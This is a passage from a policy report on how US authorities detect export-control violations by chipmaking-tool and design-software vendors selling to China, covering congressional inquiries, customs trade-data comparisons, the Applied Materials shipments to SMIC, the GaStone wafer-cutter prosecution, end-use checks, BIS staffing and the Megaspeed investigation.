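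An analyst who wanted a reward would have reason not to give TSMC that warning. IAPS estimates that whoever discovered the TSMC violation could have earned $300 million from a $1 billion fine under the Stop Stealing our Chips Act. But once TSMC had passed the finding to Commerce, TechInsights' analysts might have been unable to claim a reward, because Commerce would already have had the information from another source.

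### What the House committee learned from the toolmakers

Legislators can ask companies for records that reporters and analysts rarely see. The most detailed public account of toolmakers' Chinese customers began with the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Letter to Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturers on Sales to China* (2024). Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron all supplied data for their 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025, which committee staff combined with Chinese corporate records and other open sources. The staff also showed each company a summary of the findings about it and accepted some of the companies' comments.

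The resulting report, published in October 2025, found that Chinese customers had spent $38 billion with the five companies in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. That was 39 percent of the companies' combined revenue. China accounted for as much as 44 percent of revenue at Tokyo Electron and 36 percent at both ASML and Applied Materials, according to Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025).

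The committee also found that in 2024 the three American toolmakers sold equipment worth $786 million to Chinese companies that were already "restricted". Tokyo Electron's sales to such companies were $1.23 billion and ASML's were $2.98 billion. The American total had fallen by 56 percent since 2022, while the other two companies' sales to this group had more than tripled.

The sales in these figures were not necessarily violations. The committee called a company "restricted" if it was on any of three American government lists or was a known affiliate of a company that was. One is the Entity List. The other two deal with investment and with links to China's military, and being on them does not by itself create a licence requirement. American toolmakers could also sell to listed companies if BIS granted a licence, and most of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales did not need an American licence.

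Lam's figures show how a change in customers can look like evasion. Between 2023 and 2024, its sales to companies that were already restricted fell by about $900 million, while its sales to all the companies on the lists as of February 2025 rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. The committee suspected that Lam had redirected sales to new companies that were taking over the work of restricted ones. But several of these new companies were added to the Entity List only in December 2024, and before then selling to them did not require a licence merely because of who they were.

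The committee stated that it had not looked for illegal activity or assessed whether the toolmakers had complied with the law. Each company told the committee that its operations complied fully with the export rules or that it had adequate procedures for complying. A Reuters report carried by ARY News, *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*, said the $38 billion of purchases had broken no law, but the committee had not reached that conclusion.

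The companies' assurances deserve some caution too. Four months after the report came out, Applied Materials agreed to pay its penalty for the SMIC shipments. Some of those shipments fell within the period that the congressional committee examined, so it had collected sales data covering actual violations without setting out to find them.

The committee might have found violations if its staff had listed every sale to a company on the Entity List and asked for the licence that covered it. Applied could not have produced a licence for its Korean shipments, only its argument that it did not need one. The check would have missed a customer listed under an alias, such as Central South CAD Center, because the committee assumed that the companies' data were accurate.

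Several of the committee's recommendations would make later checks easier. It wants toolmakers to sell only to the final user, inspect factories regularly and notify BIS of exports. It also wants suitable machines to report their location. These reports could link a particular machine to a particular factory, which a finished chip cannot do.

### The Senate report on Seagate

Another congressional inquiry came closer to exposing a specific violation, though it concerned hard disks rather than chipmaking tools or design software. In October 2021, Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded in a report that Seagate had probably shipped disk drives to Huawei without the licences required by a foreign direct product rule. In 2023, BIS fined Seagate $300 million over drives worth $1.1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware.

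The sequence doesn't establish that the Senate staff provided the first lead, because BIS may already have been investigating when they published. The violation was unusually visible from outside. Seagate's two main competitors had stopped supplying Huawei after the rule changed, while Seagate had said publicly that it would continue. Outsiders could see from the rule and the companies' different responses that there might be a violation, without having to uncover a hidden buyer or trace a shipment.

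## Can trade data reveal diverted chipmaking tools?

A machine sold to a barred Chinese factory usually crosses a border, and customs offices on both sides record it. Researchers use these records to track chipmaking tools entering China, but no case against a toolmaker or design-software vendor is known to have started from trade data. The published totals are too coarse to reveal a few dozen illegal machines, and more detailed records are scattered among governments and private companies.

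### What the records contain

| Record | What it shows | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| US export filings | Each shipment from the United States, with the parties, goods and value | US agencies (the public sees only totals) |
| National customs statistics | Totals by type of goods and partner country | Anyone |
| Commercial shipment databases | Some individual shipments, often with sender and receiver | Subscribers |
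| Company accounts | A toolmaker's revenue from China | Anyone |

Most countries classify traded goods with the same six-digit codes. Heading 8486 covers most chipmaking machines and their parts, while instruments for inspecting wafers fall under other headings. China adds two more digits, so its statistics can separate plasma etchers from lithography machines.

No set of codes matches the industry exactly. David and Stewart (2024) added up imports under six codes in *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis*, a study for the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator. They warn that these codes include machines for making solar panels and leave out some chipmaking equipment. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026) used 17 equipment codes in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a study for the European Commission. Their list includes vacuum pumps, fans and filters, which chip factories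 need but many other industries also use.

The choice of customs codes can greatly change estimates of trade in chipmaking tools. Silverado's *China’s Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) reports that China imported $51.1 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2025, 9 percent of it, or about $4.6 billion, from the United States. Nikkei Asia's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*, which also used Chinese customs data, put imports from the United States at about $2 billion. The two probably counted different codes, so the $2.6 billion gap between them is probably not a sign of diverted machines.

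Commercial databases come closer to showing individual sales. TradeInt's *China Import Data for Semiconductor Manufacturing Machines Under HS Code 8486* advertises records with the exporter, importer, country of origin, value, weight and ports. Its records come from bills of lading, the receipts that carriers issue for sea freight, so machines shipped by air may be missing. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) says that the country of origin on a bill of lading can also differ from the country the ship left.

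### Comparing both sides of the same trade

If a country reports sending more machines to China than China reports receiving, some machines may have gone elsewhere or entered under a false description. David and Stewart compared both sets of figures for 2023. The last column below shows the partner's figure minus China's.

| Partner | China's reported imports ($bn) | Partner's reported exports to China ($bn) | Difference ($bn) |
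|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 11.1 | 11.1 | 0 |
| Netherlands | 7.5 | 6.8 | −0.7 |
| Singapore | 6.9 | 9.0 | +2.1 |
| United States | 5.9 | 5.3 | −0.6 |
| South Korea | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 2.0 | 0.7 | −1.3 |
| Taiwan | 1.9 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| Germany | 1.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Israel | 1.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Austria | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Hong Kong | Not given | 2.4 | Up to +2.4 |

Differences in how customs offices record trade could explain Singapore's extra $2.1 billion without any diversion. The exporting country generally records where goods are going, while the importing country records where they were made. A machine made in Malaysia that passes through a Singapore warehouse can therefore appear as a Singaporean export to China and a Chinese import from Malaysia. David and Stewart conclude that some of China's imports probably pass through Singapore and Hong Kong in this way.

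The rest of the table fits that explanation. Singapore and Hong Kong together reported up to $4.5 billion more than China attributed to them. Six other partners reported a total of $3.9 billion less than China attributed to them, so re-exports could account for as much as $3.9 billion of the $4.5 billion excess.

Import figures usually include freight and insurance and export figures usually don't, which complicates the calculation. If these costs added 2 percent, they would explain about $0.4 billion of the six partners' shortfall, leaving $3.5 billion for re-exports to explain. Another $244 million of China's imports that year were Chinese goods coming back. Hong Kong could have counted these as exports to China, but China would not have counted them as imports from Hong Kong.

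That leaves very roughly $0.4 billion to $0.8 billion. Some of it may come from timing, since a machine that leaves in December can arrive in January. Some may come from classification, if one customs office treats a module as a chipmaking machine and another treats it as a pump. Rounding in the table could also move the result by $100 million or more. The remainder could include several cases the size of Applied Materials', or none.

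Even if the gap has an innocent explanation, some of the shipments behind it could still be illegal. An illegally exported machine that passed through Singapore with its true origin on the papers would look the same in the data as a lawful re-export. South Korea's perfect match doesn't rule out illegal sales either, because a sale creates no gap if both customs offices record it in the same way.

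The gap is even larger when company accounts are compared with trade data. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA together took in nearly $19 billion in revenue from China in fiscal 2025, according to Nikkei Asia. It put China's imports of chipmaking equipment from the United States, Singapore and Malaysia at only $11.1 billion, including machines from other companies. Nikkei Asia says the three companies' revenue exceeds direct American shipments because they also supply China from factories abroad. Revenue can also include repairs and other services that never pass through customs, and a company's financial year may not match the calendar year. The accounts don't normally break down Chinese revenue by customer, so the House committee had to ask the toolmakers for those figures.

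### Sudden rises through a third country

A sharp rise in shipments from a country that used to sell China few chipmaking tools might indicate a new smuggling route, or it might mean that toolmakers have expanded production there. China's imports of these tools from Malaysia more than doubled in 2025, to $3.4 billion, while direct imports from the United States fell by more than a third. Charles Shi, an analyst at the investment bank Needham, told Nikkei Asia that the rise in imports from Southeast Asia came mainly from American toolmakers expanding there. Lam Research, for example, was building large plants in Malaysia.

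New rules can also cause a surge in lawful trade. TechNode (2023) reported that China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose 93 percent from a year earlier in the third quarter of 2023, and that its imports of lithography machines almost quadrupled. Japan and the Netherlands were introducing export restrictions that year. Machines arrive six months to a year after being ordered, so buyers had probably ordered many of these before the new rules took effect.

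Bonnet and colleagues tried to separate the effect of American restrictions from such general growth. Using monthly export data from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024, they tested whether exports of restricted types of equipment to China grew faster than exports of the same equipment to other countries, and faster than exports of unrestricted products to China.

Exports of restricted types of equipment to China from countries other than the United States rose by 66 percent relative to these comparisons, or about $11.5 billion a year. The increase was 139 percent for the European Union and 65 percent for Japan. American exports of such equipment did not change significantly. The paper's main explanation is that Chinese chipmakers bought from suppliers not bound by the American rules, partly because they feared tighter rules later. These purchases could be legal.

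They then looked for signs that American equipment was reaching China through Southeast Asia. American exports of the restricted types to ten countries there did not change significantly after the rules came in, and neither did exports to Singapore alone. But the estimate is so imprecise that its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 21 percent to a rise of about 56 percent, so substantial rerouting could have gone unnoticed.

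Other countries' exports of this equipment to Southeast Asia rose, by about 21 percent in one version of the test. The paper describes the rise as a possible sign of rerouting, but not as definitive evidence of violations. It did not examine what the Southeast Asian countries then sent to China. New chip factories in the region could also have bought the machines for their own use.

The study could not have detected the Applied Materials shipments. It left out restrictions on individual companies, such as SMIC's listing, and its rerouting test covered Southeast Asia rather than South Korea. And the first equipment rule it examined dates from October 2022, four months after the last completed shipment.

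### Matching machines to factories

Analysts can also compare the machines entering a region with the needs of its known chip factories. If a city imports far more etchers than those factories could use, some may be going to a secret plant or on to another buyer. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2026) used regional figures to show that equipment imports were increasingly concentrated in places with major factories, including Shanghai, Guangdong and Beijing. This is normal for an expanding industry, and TechInsights did not present it as evidence of diversion.

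Finding diverted tools in trade data requires a good estimate of how many machines factories need, and in China that number keeps changing. China accounted for 42 percent of the world's spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from 34 percent the year before, according to Silverado's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2025). A factory may order machines long before it can use them, or keep spares in case new rules cut off supplies. Chinese toolmakers also supply a growing share of the equipment, so imports alone are a less and less reliable measure of a factory's capacity.

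Even a perfect count of the tools imported into a city might not separate lawful buyers from barred ones. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes two neighbouring SMIC buildings joined by an overhead track that carries wafers between them. One is on the Entity List and makes advanced chips, while the other can import tools for older ones. SemiAnalysis regards them as effectively one factory and suspects that they share production, which regional import totals cannot confirm or rule out.

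### What the Applied Materials shipments would have looked like

The 54 machines that Applied completed in South Korea and sent to SMIC were worth about $118 million, or $2.2 million each. In 2021, the busiest year, 37 of them would have added about $81 million to Korea's exports to China. Korea's two figures in the table above both round to $2.7 billion but could differ by up to $100 million, so rounding could hide the whole year's violations.

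Monthly figures would have made the shipments easier to see. Eleven machines were shipped in October 2021. At the average price, they were worth about $24 million, roughly a tenth of the average monthly equipment trade between Korea and China in 2023. They would have stood out more in statistics that counted ion implanters separately. But one large order from a lawful customer could have caused the same rise. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*, Korean-owned chip factories in China could receive equipment without a licence until 2025, when the bureau closed what it calls a loophole.

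Comparing Korea's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports from Korea would probably not have helped either. If Applied declared the finished machines as Korean, as it considered them to be, both countries would have recorded the trade and the figures would have matched. If it declared them as American, Korea's figure would have been higher than China's, but lawful re-exports from Singapore create the same kind of gap.

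Records of individual shipments offered better clues. For example, each implanter also needed an outer enclosure and an automated wafer loader. Applied had these made in Asia and shipped them from Singapore directly to SMIC, and the Bureau of Industry and Security accepts that American rules did not cover them. An analyst who saw enclosures still arriving at SMIC after Applied had stopped sending implanters from Massachusetts could have asked what SMIC was putting inside them.

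An analyst would not have found that clue in American filings, because the enclosures never entered the United States. Chinese customs could see both deliveries to SMIC but had no reason to tell BIS.

Before the switch to Korea, the shipping papers on the crates from Massachusetts listed SMIC as the customer and China as the destination. BIS does not describe the papers for the Korean route in its order. If they listed only Applied's subsidiary, even a search of the American filings for SMIC's name would have missed those shipments.

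### Sales that trade data cannot separate or see

Customs codes classify machines by function, not by who may buy them, so legal and illegal shipments can share a code. Even if all 54 implanters had arrived in a single year, they would have made up only about 0.2 percent of China's equipment imports at the 2025 level of $51 billion. Diversion would have to be many times larger to stand out from the normal variation in imports.

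Parts are even harder to trace in trade data than whole machines. A barred factory can need thousands of small components, and some fall under general customs codes for pumps, switches or filters. Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that European and Japanese suppliers can replace many American parts, so a rise in European shipments might reflect lawful substitution. An industry executive also told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies take consumable parts from one machine to repair another, which leaves no customs record.

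Trade data also omits any sale made inside China. The flowmeters and pressure gauges in the Exyte case came from distributors already in China, so the illegal deliveries crossed no border. Almost all design software is missing too, because customers download it.

### Can better data tools produce cases?

BIS officials have not publicly credited trade data with starting any of the known toolmaker and EDA cases. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026) cited the Cadence, Exyte and Applied Materials penalties to Congress as evidence of the agency's success, but did not explain how any of the cases began. Because the agency was asking for money for "advanced analytics", it would have had good reason to mention a major case that began with an analysis of trade records. But it might also have kept quiet to protect its methods, so the omission is only weak evidence that there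 was no such case.

For years, BIS has had poor tools for searching trade data. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026) examined how staff chose exports for closer checks under the controls on Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Staff searched millions of shipping records by hand and tracked suspicious ones in spreadsheets. One specialist looked back 12 months and another as far as five years. Most staff did not know of the agency's main guidelines for choosing targets or did not use them. None kept records of their analysis, so BIS had no good way to learn which searches had worked.

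The audit did not cover chipmaking tools, but other accounts of the agency's technology are similar. *Improved Export Controls Enforcement Technology Needed for U.S. National Security*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reported that analysts relied mainly on Google searches and Excel and that their databases often crashed. It argued that modest investment could make the analysts five to ten times as productive, but BIS has published no before-and-after comparison that would test this forecast.

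Several proposals aim to replace these systems. The budget request for fiscal year 2025 included money for AI tools and automatic alerts about suspicious export patterns, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*. A House bill, H.R. 4920, would require BIS to replace its main computer systems and add analysis of outside trade data and commercial databases, according to Congress Docket. BIS told auditors that it plans to overhaul its information technology, including the system that tracks its checks and investigations, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026).

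Better software would still need the right records. Export Compliance Daily's *Former Official* (2025) reports that Matt Borman, a former senior BIS official, has argued that the agency needs more information about controlled goods leaving third countries. That information would have covered the Korean leg of Applied's route, which faster searches of American filings would have missed.

In a May 2026 letter, Senator Jim Banks pressed BIS to buy commercial tools that map corporate relationships and flag anomalies (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Senator Banks Urges BIS to Modernize Technology to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). His main example was the TSMC chip in Huawei's processor, which this report uses as a comparison case. TechInsights found the chip by opening the product. The example supports his argument for buying chip analysis, but it does not show that software can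 find violations in trade records.

Automatic alerts can also overwhelm the people who check them. The United States recorded about 1.8 million exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal year 2024. Suppose one in 10,000 was illegal. A screening system that caught all 180 illegal shipments but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would produce about 18,000 false alarms, or 100 for every real violation. Licence records and customer histories could rule out many of the false alarms, but someone would have to investigate the others.

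That is a serious problem for BIS, whose staff already have "more cases and leads than they can handle", as its head told Congress in July (Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*). The agency has asked for 290 more enforcement agents and 57 more positions to generate leads and prosecute cases, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Without the extra investigators, BIS would gain more from a tool that picked out the most promising of its existing leads than from one that added thousands of new ones.

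## What do the Strike Force and other government investigators find for themselves?

Government investigators sometimes look for violations without a tip from a company, an insider or a newspaper. They visit buyers abroad, read reports from banks and exchange information with foreign police. But in the clearest American criminal case over a chipmaking machine, which concerns a single wafer cutter, prosecutors did not disclose how they learned of it.

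### What the Strike Force was set up to do

The Disruptive Technology Strike Force put agents from BIS, the FBI and Homeland Security Investigations on joint teams with prosecutors. In *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*, the Department of Commerce promised teams in more than ten cities. By mid-2023, the Strike Force's members included 14 US Attorneys' Offices (Indest, 2023, *Disruptive Technology Strike Force Initiates Federal Prosecutions Targeting Trade Secret Theft*).

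Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Control Enforcement and Prosecution Is Aim of New Strike Force* explains that the teams were to prosecute crimes and strengthen BIS's civil enforcement. Their priorities included supercomputing, artificial intelligence and "advanced manufacturing equipment", a category that covers chipmaking tools. The two departments also planned to use data analysis and intelligence reports to find cases. A lead from an intelligence agency would rarely appear in court papers, because prosecutors avoid revealing secret sources.

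In May 2023, the Strike Force announced its first results, which were charges in five cases and four arrests (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Announces Five Cases as Part of Recently Launched Disruptive Technology*). Two cases were about exports to Russia, one was about Iranian weapons programmes, and two were about stolen trade secrets that benefited China (Ambrose, 2023, *New DOJ Technology Protection Team Makes First Charges*). None was about selling chipmaking tools to China.

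The Strike Force was only three months old at the time, and export investigations usually take years, so its members had probably been working on most of these cases before it existed. The total number of Strike Force cases is therefore a poor measure of how many violations the teams discovered, because it depends on which prosecutions the departments chose to group under that name.

It is also unclear how active the Strike Force still is. In their November 2026 statement on Megaspeed, the Commerce and Justice Departments described the kind of joint work the Strike Force was created for but did not mention it. They reported that, under the Trump administration, prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of semiconductor smuggling. Those cases concerned chips, not the machines that make them. Neither department appears to have announced that the Strike Force has ended, so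 its teams may be continuing under the old name or without one.

### A wafer cutter for Chengdu GaStone

In August 2014 BIS put Chengdu GaStone Technology, a Chinese company, on the Entity List. Prosecutors allege that nine months later two Chinese nationals, Han Li and Lin Chen, began trying to get the company a DTX-150 Automatic Diamond Scriber Breaker, a machine that cuts a finished wafer into separate chips. Dynatex International of Santa Rosa, California, makes the machine.

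GaStone could not receive the machine without a licence. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Arrested in United States for Alleged Scheme to Illegally Export*, Li and Chen presented another company, Jiangsu Hantang International, as the buyer and final user, and told Dynatex to make sure the export information did not name GaStone as the recipient. Searching the filings for the names of listed companies would have missed this sale, as it would have missed Cadence's sales to an alias.

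Police arrested Chen in Chicago on 24 April 2024, according to the law firm Willkie, and prosecutors unsealed the indictment the next day. Prosecutors believed Li was in China. They charged both with conspiracy, smuggling, causing false export information to be filed, and violating IEEPA, the emergency-powers law that supported export controls before ECRA.

Chen later pleaded guilty to causing an unlawful export. He admitted that he and Li had meant to obtain the machine for GaStone, Courthouse News reported. The charge carried a maximum of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and the judge set sentencing for January 2025.

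The Justice Department named the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and BIS as the investigators but did not explain what had alerted them. The seller, Dynatex, may have done so. If Li and Chen told Dynatex to leave GaStone's name off the paperwork, someone there had probably heard who the real customer was, and the instruction would have been a good reason to call BIS. Investigators might equally have been watching GaStone since its listing, or have come across the deal while looking into something else.

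The dates make it unlikely that the Strike Force found the case. The alleged conspiracy ended in August 2018. Prosecutors normally had five years to bring such charges, so they had probably filed the sealed indictment by August 2023, when the Strike Force was six months old. The Justice Department did not mention the Strike Force when it announced the charges, although all three investigating agencies belong to it.

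The public learned of the case much later than investigators did. Chen was arrested almost nine years after the alleged scheme began and more than five and a half years after it ended. Prosecutors often keep an indictment sealed until they can arrest the defendant, so they may have spent part of that time waiting for Chen to travel.

### Why investigators catch traders more often than toolmakers

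Criminal export cases typically involve individuals like Li and Chen, who buy a few items through a small company and lie about where the goods are going. The lie makes the crime easier to prove. Prosecutors had to show that the two men knew GaStone was the real buyer and hid it, and an instruction to a seller is good evidence of both.

Applied Materials, a large toolmaker, shipped openly to SMIC, relying on a legal theory. Investigators could test that theory only with the company's own records, so surveillance or an undercover purchase would have added little.

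Trade-secret cases, such as the two in the first Strike Force group, also differ because the technology company is usually the victim. It has good reason to search its computers for copied files and call the FBI. When the same company makes an illegal sale, it has reason not to investigate or report it, so the government cannot expect as many tips as it gets about theft.

Individuals can also escape punishment in ways that toolmakers cannot. Police could arrest Chen because he was in Chicago, but they could not reach Li in China. Applied Materials and Cadence both paid penalties. So although the government finds evidence against traders more easily, it collects penalties more easily from large vendors.

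### What a visit to the buyer can reveal

American officials can check where an export went by visiting the buyer, which is called an end-use check. They compare what they find with the licence application or shipping papers. The method suits chipmaking tools in some ways, since a machine that weighs several tonnes and has a serial number is hard to hide at short notice. If officials had visited Jiangsu Hantang and asked to see the wafer cutter, the company would have had to explain why it wasn't there.

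But on a visit, officials can check only what they already know to ask about. Someone checking a licensed machine at SMIC would have had no obvious reason to ask about implanters from South Korea, because Applied had not listed them on any licence application. Officials can confirm that an etcher is in the right building without learning which chips it helps to make. Checking design software means inspecting computers, so a customer can easily show officials one copy while using another elsewhere.

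In China, American officials also need the Chinese Ministry of Commerce to arrange their visits and accompany them. The ministry can delay or refuse a visit, and the buyer knows about it in advance. The ministry has little reason to help the United States prove that a Chinese chip factory broke American rules.

BIS gained some leverage in October 2022 by announcing that if a foreign government prevented a check for 60 days, BIS would begin moving the buyer onto its Unverified List, which makes sales more difficult. After another 60 days, BIS could start adding the buyer to the Entity List. China then allowed more visits, and in December BIS took about two dozen Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing its checks.

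That was an improvement, though it mostly helps with buyers that want to keep importing lawfully. The threat does not deter a factory already on the Entity List, and BIS cannot use it against a secret factory without knowing the address.

Checks are easier in a country that cooperates. In one chip case, for example, agents inspected Megaspeed jointly with Singaporean police. The agents were already investigating the company, so the visit could give them evidence but not their first lead.

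### Banks, customs officers and foreign police

Banks can see connections between payments that the seller and customs offices may miss. If a company with no factory pays for a wafer cutter soon after receiving the same sum from a chipmaker, the bank has reason to suspect that the chipmaker is the real buyer. In November 2023, BIS and FinCEN, the Treasury office that receives banks' reports of suspicious activity, asked banks to include a common search term in reports about export-control evasion so that investigators could find them among the millions of others.

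No toolmaker or EDA case is publicly confirmed to have begun with a bank report. Some could have begun that way without the public knowing, because American law generally forbids banks and officials to reveal that a report exists. A payment to Applied Materials from a regular Chinese customer would not have looked suspicious anyway. Bank reports are more likely to help expose front companies such as Jiangsu Hantang.

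Customs officers can open a crate and compare the machine inside with its description. They can stop an illegal export before it leaves, which almost no other source of leads can do. But inspecting the wafer cutter at an American port would only have confirmed that it matched its description. The false part of the paperwork was the name of the user, who was thousands of miles away. Officers who opened Applied's crates would have found implanter parts on their way to Applied's own subsidiary, as expected.

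Police and intelligence services in allied countries matter most when a toolmaker is foreign. Most of the known cases in those countries involve stolen knowledge. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a Russian former employee of ASML to three years in prison for sharing sensitive chip technology with a contact in Russia, in breach of sanctions. In 2023 a South Korean court jailed a former researcher at SEMES, a Samsung subsidiary that builds chipmaking equipment, for leaking its wafer-cleaning technology to China.

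Both cases involved people who took information from a toolmaker, rather than a toolmaker that sold a machine without permission, and the Dutch case did not involve China. The cases show that allied authorities will prosecute leaks from the industry, but they are weak evidence about whether those authorities would notice an improper sale by ASML or a Korean supplier.

American and allied rules also differ. Applied's machines went from South Korea to SMIC without the American licence they needed. A Korean customs officer could have examined every machine and found nothing wrong under Korean law. Unless BIS had already asked for help, the officer would have had no reason to alert American officials.

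### More leads than investigators

BIS has few people to follow up leads. In 2024 it had roughly 150 enforcement agents, and around a dozen officers abroad who carry out checks and work with foreign governments. Those officers cover whole regions and every kind of controlled item, from aircraft parts to chemicals. Congress gave the bureau about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, less than Applied Materials paid in its February 2026 settlement.

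The 290 additional agents the bureau has requested would therefore far outnumber its whole force of two years earlier. Even if Congress agrees, the new agents will need training, and few will know the difference between an etcher and an implanter at first.

Meanwhile, the bureau has taken on more work. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* describes a small office that has to vet Nvidia's proposed chip sales to China and the Middle East while running many inquiries into whole industries. The article attributes the delays to staff losses, licensing bottlenecks and a lack of policy direction.

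The article is about licensing, but losing licensing staff can hurt enforcement too, because licensing officers know which factories want which machines. An officer who had handled Applied's applications for two years might have wondered why SMIC was not complaining about missing implanters. A replacement would have had only the application forms to go on.

There are too few agents to pursue every lead, so supervisors have to choose. A case against a small trader who lied on a form may be quicker than one against a toolmaker with a large legal department and a plausible defence. But there is also reason to pursue the toolmaker, since it can ship more equipment than dozens of traders. BIS does not publish the leads it sets aside, so outsiders cannot tell how it has chosen.

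### How long Megaspeed took

The Megaspeed investigation, included for comparison, concerns Nvidia's AI chips rather than chipmaking tools or design software. It shows in unusual detail what can happen after investigators get a first lead. The table combines the official account with press reports.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce opens an investigation |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed |
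| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; BIS agents and Singaporean police inspect it |
| Late 2025 | The case moves to the Justice Department, according to *The New York Times* |
| November 2026 | Commerce blacklists Megaspeed; the two departments confirm a criminal investigation |

The official confirmation came about 22 to 35 months after the investigation began, depending on when in 2024 it started. Some of that time was ordinary investigative work. The move to the Justice Department is harder to interpret.

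In their joint statement, the departments presented the move as the next step after the inspection. *The New York Times* gave a more troubling account, which Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026) quotes at length. Nvidia's general counsel had emailed the Commerce agents to ask about the case and told them that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given him permission. This alarmed the agents, and according to the newspaper's sources, officials then moved the case quickly so that nobody could later claim it was compromised.

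The two accounts give the same order of events but different reasons. If the newspaper's sources are right, the transfer interrupted the Commerce agents' work but may also have saved the case. It is unclear what led Nvidia's lawyer to write.

Megaspeed stayed off the Entity List for about 17 months after the inspection. *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December* (Stanciuc, 2026) dates the blacklisting to November. *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the Treasury secretary complained that his department, Defense and State had all wanted restrictions, but only Commerce could impose them.

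Keeping a suspect off the Entity List can help investigators, since a listed company learns that the government is interested in it, but it also leaves other sellers uninformed. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that Nvidia, which had stopped its own sales to Megaspeed, told the *Financial Times* that Megaspeed had been neither on the list nor the subject of an "is-informed" letter. Another supplier that checked the list in early 2026 would not have found Megaspeed there. Toolmakers and EDA vendors face the same difficulty. BIS warned Cadence about its customer's alias seven months before adding the alias to the list, where other vendors could see it.

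The dispute could produce evidence about toolmakers as well. On 1 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, asked Commerce for a list of every "is-informed" letter BIS had issued since the start of 2025. The list should include the letters to the EDA vendors in May 2025 and any to toolmakers about Hua Hong. If the committee published it, outsiders could finally check some sales against the rules that applied to them at the time.

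### Did officials block investigations?

In November 2026 former Commerce officials alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). On 3 December, sources in CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) said that interference from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others had frustrated some investigators so much that they took their cases to the FBI.

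Dozens of investigations into suspected transfers of Nvidia chips to China had almost stopped in 2025, according to passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). One former official told CBS that "cases died inside Commerce". The report also accused Kessler of intervening.

Lutnick's spokesperson called the allegations "completely false" (EconoTimes, *Blanche Denies Justice Department Probe Into Lutnick Over Nvidia Export Controls*, 2026). Attorney General Todd Blanche denied that the Justice Department was investigating Lutnick and argued that a long discussion among senior officials does not establish a crime. Lutnick is due to answer the Senate Banking Committee's questions under oath on 17 December, in a transcribed interview rather than the public hearing first planned (Lotz, *Lutnick reschedules Senate testimony, which now will be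 behind closed doors*, 2026).

The accusations concern chips, and none of the published claims involves a toolmaker or EDA vendor. BIS settled with Cadence in July 2025 and with Applied Materials in February 2026, so its leaders did not stop every large case about China. The two departments point to an eighteen-fold increase in export penalties over the Biden administration.

That increase does little to rebut the former officials, though, because the government had been investigating both Cadence and Applied for years before Lutnick took office. Penalties in 2025 and 2026 mostly come from much older leads. If investigators had stopped following new leads in 2025, settlements might not drop until near the end of the decade.

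The alleged transfers to the FBI would also make it harder to tell from the record who found what. Suppose a BIS agent spots a suspicious shipment and gives the file to the FBI because his own superiors will not act, and prosecutors bring charges two years later. The announcement would probably credit the FBI with the investigation, and prosecutors would not need to mention in the court papers that the first lead came from BIS.

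## Which routes produced the known cases, and how much goes undetected?

The table covers the known cases involving chipmaking tools and design software. Two of these cases remain unproven. Time to detection runs from the first violation to the earliest date by which an authority or the company had clearly noticed it.

| Case | First lead | First publicity | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toolmaker and EDA cases** | | | |
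| Cadence | Inferred: BIS's interest in Phytium | April 2021, article on Phytium's American design software | At most 5 years 4 months |
| Applied Materials | Unknown | October 2022, company disclosed a subpoena | At most 19 months from the first completed shipment |
| Coastal | Unknown; BIS approached the company | April 2026, settlement | Unknown |
| Wafer cutter for Chengdu GaStone | Unknown | April 2024, arrest and indictment | At most about 8 years |
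| Synopsys (no finding) | Unknown | December 2021, company disclosed a subpoena | Unknown |
| ASML machine or parts in China (suspicion only) | Unknown | June 2026, press report | Unknown |
| **Comparison cases** | | | |
| Exyte | Self-disclosure | January 2026, penalty | At least 1 year |
| GlobalFoundries | Self-disclosure | 2024, penalty | At least 20 months |
| Bosch | Self-disclosure | June 2026, penalty | At least 4 years |
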